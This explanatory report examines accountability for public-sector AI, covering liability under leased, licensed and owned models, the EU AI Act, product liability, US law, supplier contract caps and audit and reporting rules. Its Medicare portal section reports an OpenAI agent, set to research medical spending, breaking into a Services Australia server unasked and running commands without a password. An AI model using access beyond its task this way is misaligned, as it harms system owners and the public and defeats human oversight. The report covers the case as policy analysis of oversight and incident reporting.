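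These safeguards conflict with Sanders's plan, because a fund that can't vote can't restrain the companies. His commission could restrain them, but its independence depends on limits to the president's power to remove its members, and the Trump administration has challenged similar limits at other agencies. A president who overcame those limits could gain influence over half the votes in every large American AI company.

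Keeping the income separate from the power to intervene would be safer. A passive fund could collect the public's share of the profits. Congress could give a regulator with no shares the power to delay a dangerous release, subject to court review. The Fable 5 order showed that a government can stop a model without owning shares, but Anthropic complained that it got no details, which shows why that power needs published rules. Public compute would also help, because universities with their own machines could test models and train smaller ones without permission from a developer or the White House, provided the government couldn't cut them off for publishing unwelcome results.

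## Who is accountable when a leased, licensed or owned system does harm?

People harmed by a public agency's AI system usually have no contract with the company that supplied it. In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a welfare benefit of $600 a month. The agency's AI assistant mistakes her fortnightly payslips for weekly ones, calculates her income as twice what it is and recommends refusal, and a caseworker signs the refusal letter. She wins an appeal five months later and the agency pays her the missing $3,000, but by then she owes $900 in late fees and has lost her flat.

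Her appeal works the same way whether the agency leases, licenses or owns its model, because she has to prove only what she earned. The arrangement does affect whether anyone can find out what went wrong, who can fix it, and who pays for the fees and the flat.

### One refusal under four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the evidence? | Who can correct the fault? | Whom can the claimant sue? | Who finally pays? |
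|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The agency has her file and the answer; the supplier has the model and its own records | The agency can change its instructions; only the supplier can change the model | The agency; the supplier with difficulty | The agency, less what it recovers under the supplier's liability cap |
| Licensed weights | The agency, except for the training data | The agency if the licence allows changes, otherwise the developer | The agency; the developer with difficulty | The agency, less what the negotiated contract makes the developer pay |
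| Fine-tuned open model | The agency, often without the original training data | The agency | The agency, and perhaps a contractor that did the fine-tuning | The agency, or the contractor if its contract says so |
| Model the agency built | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency |

Under hosted access, the agency may be unable to reproduce a mistake in a claimant's case. A supplier that keeps prompts for 30 days will have deleted hers long before she wins her appeal, and it may have retired the model version too. With licensed weights, the agency can run her payslips through the same version again. With a fine-tuned open model, it can also compare its copy with the original to see whether its fine-tuning caused the mistake.

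An agency that builds its own model can't blame a supplier, but it alone holds the evidence against itself. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a warning, although it used simple automation rather than AI. The government's own system spread people's annual income evenly over the year, and the government used the results to demand repayment of benefits that many had been entitled to. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

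### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to the "provider", defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, a term that includes public authorities, according to Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*.

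The Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must test and document them, and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people supervise the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

An agency that buys a ready-made benefits assistant is normally a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, it can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that rebrands a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties even if the original supplier customised it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system*. The agency and supplier can still divide the work by contract,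 according to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*.

Of the ways an organization can become a system's provider, changing the system's purpose is probably the easiest to overlook. If caseworkers start using a general office chatbot to decide who gets a benefit, their agency may have become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code.

The Act has a separate test for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that someone who modifies such a model can become its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few agencies will come close to that threshold. Switzerland trained its Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens, so one pass of fine-tuning would need about 5 trillion to reach it. An agency that fine-tuned Apertus on 50,000 benefit cases of 2,000 tokens each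 would use only 100 million. It would therefore not become the provider of the model, but it could still be the provider of the benefits system built on it.

The original provider must then cooperate and make the necessary information available, according to Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. But it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that ignores such a restriction could take on a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to share information with its provider.

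Developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to give technical documentation to authorities or to companies that build on it, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppliers of other free and open-source components needn't sign the information-sharing agreement. These exemptions don't cover our agency, because a benefits system is high-risk even if it runs on an open model.

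The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The dates below come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
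| August 2, 2026 | Fines for those providers; a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans added by the amendments; machine-readable marking of AI content for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

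A European claimant who is refused a benefit today can't yet rely on the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Those rules apply from December 2027, but they won't immediately cover systems already in use unless the design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If a company disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Companies can't exclude this liability by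 contract.

The Directive would probably do little for our claimant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as late fees. She might have a claim if losing her flat caused a diagnosable illness, though she would have to link the illness to the payslip error.

Fine-tuning can change who is liable for harms the Directive covers, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control becomes liable as its maker. Developers who share open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their model into a commercial product isn't. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims for financial loss depend mainly on national law.

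### What could the claimant recover in the United States?

American courts also make it hard to recover purely financial losses from a company with which the victim has no contract. In a negligence claim, our claimant would have to show that the supplier owed her a duty of care and broke it. Most states don't let people sue for negligence, or for a defective product, if they have lost only money, with no injury or property damage. Courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's death, but the parties settled before an appeals court could rule on the question.

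Suing the agency also has limits. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that federal courts couldn't make Illinois pay welfare benefits it had wrongly withheld, though they could order its officials to follow the rules in future. The federal government allows some negligence claims against it but keeps its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement. Contractors can share the government's immunity if they carry out its valid instructions, but the Court held in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that they lose it if they break those instructions. A supplier would struggle to claim this immunity for a model that misread a payslip, because the agency hadn't instructed it to make that error.

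Victims can wait years for compensation, as they did in Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, using a system that contractors had built. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that no official had checked and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court let the victims seek damages from the state under the state constitution, and Michigan settled for $20 million.

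### What two suppliers promise to pay

The agency might try to recover its losses from the supplier. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 both limit the company's liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the agency pays $400,000 a year, and the same fault costs 2,000 claimants $900 each in late fees. If the agency has to compensate them, it owes $1.8 million and can recover at most $400,000. Under the same formula, an agency that paid $1 for the year, as in the 2025 promotional offers, could recover at most $1 unless it had negotiated a higher cap.

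Both companies also promise an indemnity, meaning that they will defend the customer against claims that the service infringes intellectual property and pay the resulting damages. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't cover the model's answers if the customer ignored or switched off relevant safety features. Anthropic's doesn't cover claims that an answer contains a patented invention. Both exclude infringement that results from combining the service with other technology, which is what an agency does when it builds an assistant. Neither indemnity would compensate a claimant if the model got her income wrong.

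The terms also require the customer to cover the supplier's costs in some cases, such as when someone sues the supplier because the customer broke the supplier's usage policy. US federal agencies generally can't accept such an open-ended promise, since it could commit money that Congress hasn't approved. Common open-source licences give the customer even less protection than the two suppliers do. Apache 2.0, for example, provides the software "as is" and disclaims nearly all liability.

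A cap on the supplier's liability is reasonable up to a point. A supplier that earns a fraction of a cent per answer can't insure every decision customers make with its system, and it doesn't control how carefully a caseworker checks a refusal. But the agency can't prevent a fault introduced by a new version of the model. A fairer contract would keep the low cap for ordinary mistakes and set a much higher one for harm that follows a change the supplier didn't announce. Many buyers start from older templates, and Morgan Lewis' *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (2026) warns that standard outsourcing terms may not fully cover AI risks, including liability.

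### The Medicare portal breach

Even a good contract protects only the people who signed it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia hadn't asked it to do anything. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending.

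Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, OpenAI's agent failed to get non-public data from another health body and turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

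OpenAI recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency on September 10, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

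On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but withheld the findings behind them. Officials described the direct harm as minor. They plan a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or refusing independent checks, with legislation due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The police haven't opened an investigation because nobody has formally reported a crime.

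The law has not yet changed. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review set no start date. For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

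### How secrecy weakens oversight

Public agencies, like companies, can cite trade secrets to avoid explaining how their systems work. Idaho used a formula to cut disabled people's care budgets and refused to show them how it worked, calling it a trade secret. They sued, and the evidence showed that the state had based the formula on unreliable data. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that someone refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to a real explanation. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

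National security is harder to challenge as a reason for withholding information, as the journalists who sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts found. Albanese suggested national security was the reason for withholding the full Medicare review. Australians can read the recommendations, but they can't check whether they address whatever went wrong inside the government.

Sometimes an agency has not kept the records that would show what went wrong. If our benefits agency kept only the final letter, a court could order it to hand over everything it had and still not learn that the assistant had doubled the figure for the claimant's income.

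### Would audits, reports, logs and registers help?

Audit rights in a contract let a customer test a system before it harms anyone, but only if the customer has the skill to test it and wants to know the results. They would not have helped Services Australia in the Medicare case, because it had no contract covering OpenAI's agent. Illinois's SB 315 is one of several new state laws that rely on audits instead of leaving them to contracts. Such audits might reveal that a developer tests its models badly, but they are much less likely to explain why a system turned one person down. That person would still need another law to get compensation.

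Audit laws also need enforcement. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but the law let employers judge that for themselves, so outsiders couldn't tell who was breaking it.

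A reporting duty would have helped Australia only to a limited extent. OpenAI told the agency 83 days after the breach, which it had recorded by day 54. A rule giving companies 15 days from discovery would have brought the notice forward by about two weeks, to August 27 at the latest, and a 72-hour rule would have brought it forward to August 15. To shorten the first 54 days, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while the agents are working. It should also name an office that reads such reports immediately.

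How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report "critical safety incidents". The definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that exposed file names might not count. A broader definition would catch more warnings but could give officials too many trivial reports to handle. One solution is to require a quick notice to the affected organisation after any unauthorised access, and a full report to the regulator only for serious cases.

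Retained logs would help our claimant most, because they could show which payslip the assistant misread and which version of the model was responsible. The EU's six-month minimum could be too short for someone who discovers the mistake a year later. The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, has five years to pursue a breach, and Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* advises companies to consider that when deciding how long to keep records. But logs of benefit claims contain people's income, health and family details, and keeping them for years gives hackers another target. An agency could delete most logs once the time for appeals has passed and preserve the relevant ones as soon as someone complains.

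Public registers are cheap, and they let people find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can challenge it. The EU will require public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems, though entries on policing and migration will go in a section closed to the public. Registers depend on officials filling them in. Britain made its algorithm register mandatory for central government departments in early 2024, but The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had registered a use of AI since the requirement began. A simple way to enforce registration would be to bar agencies from paying a supplier until its system is on the register.
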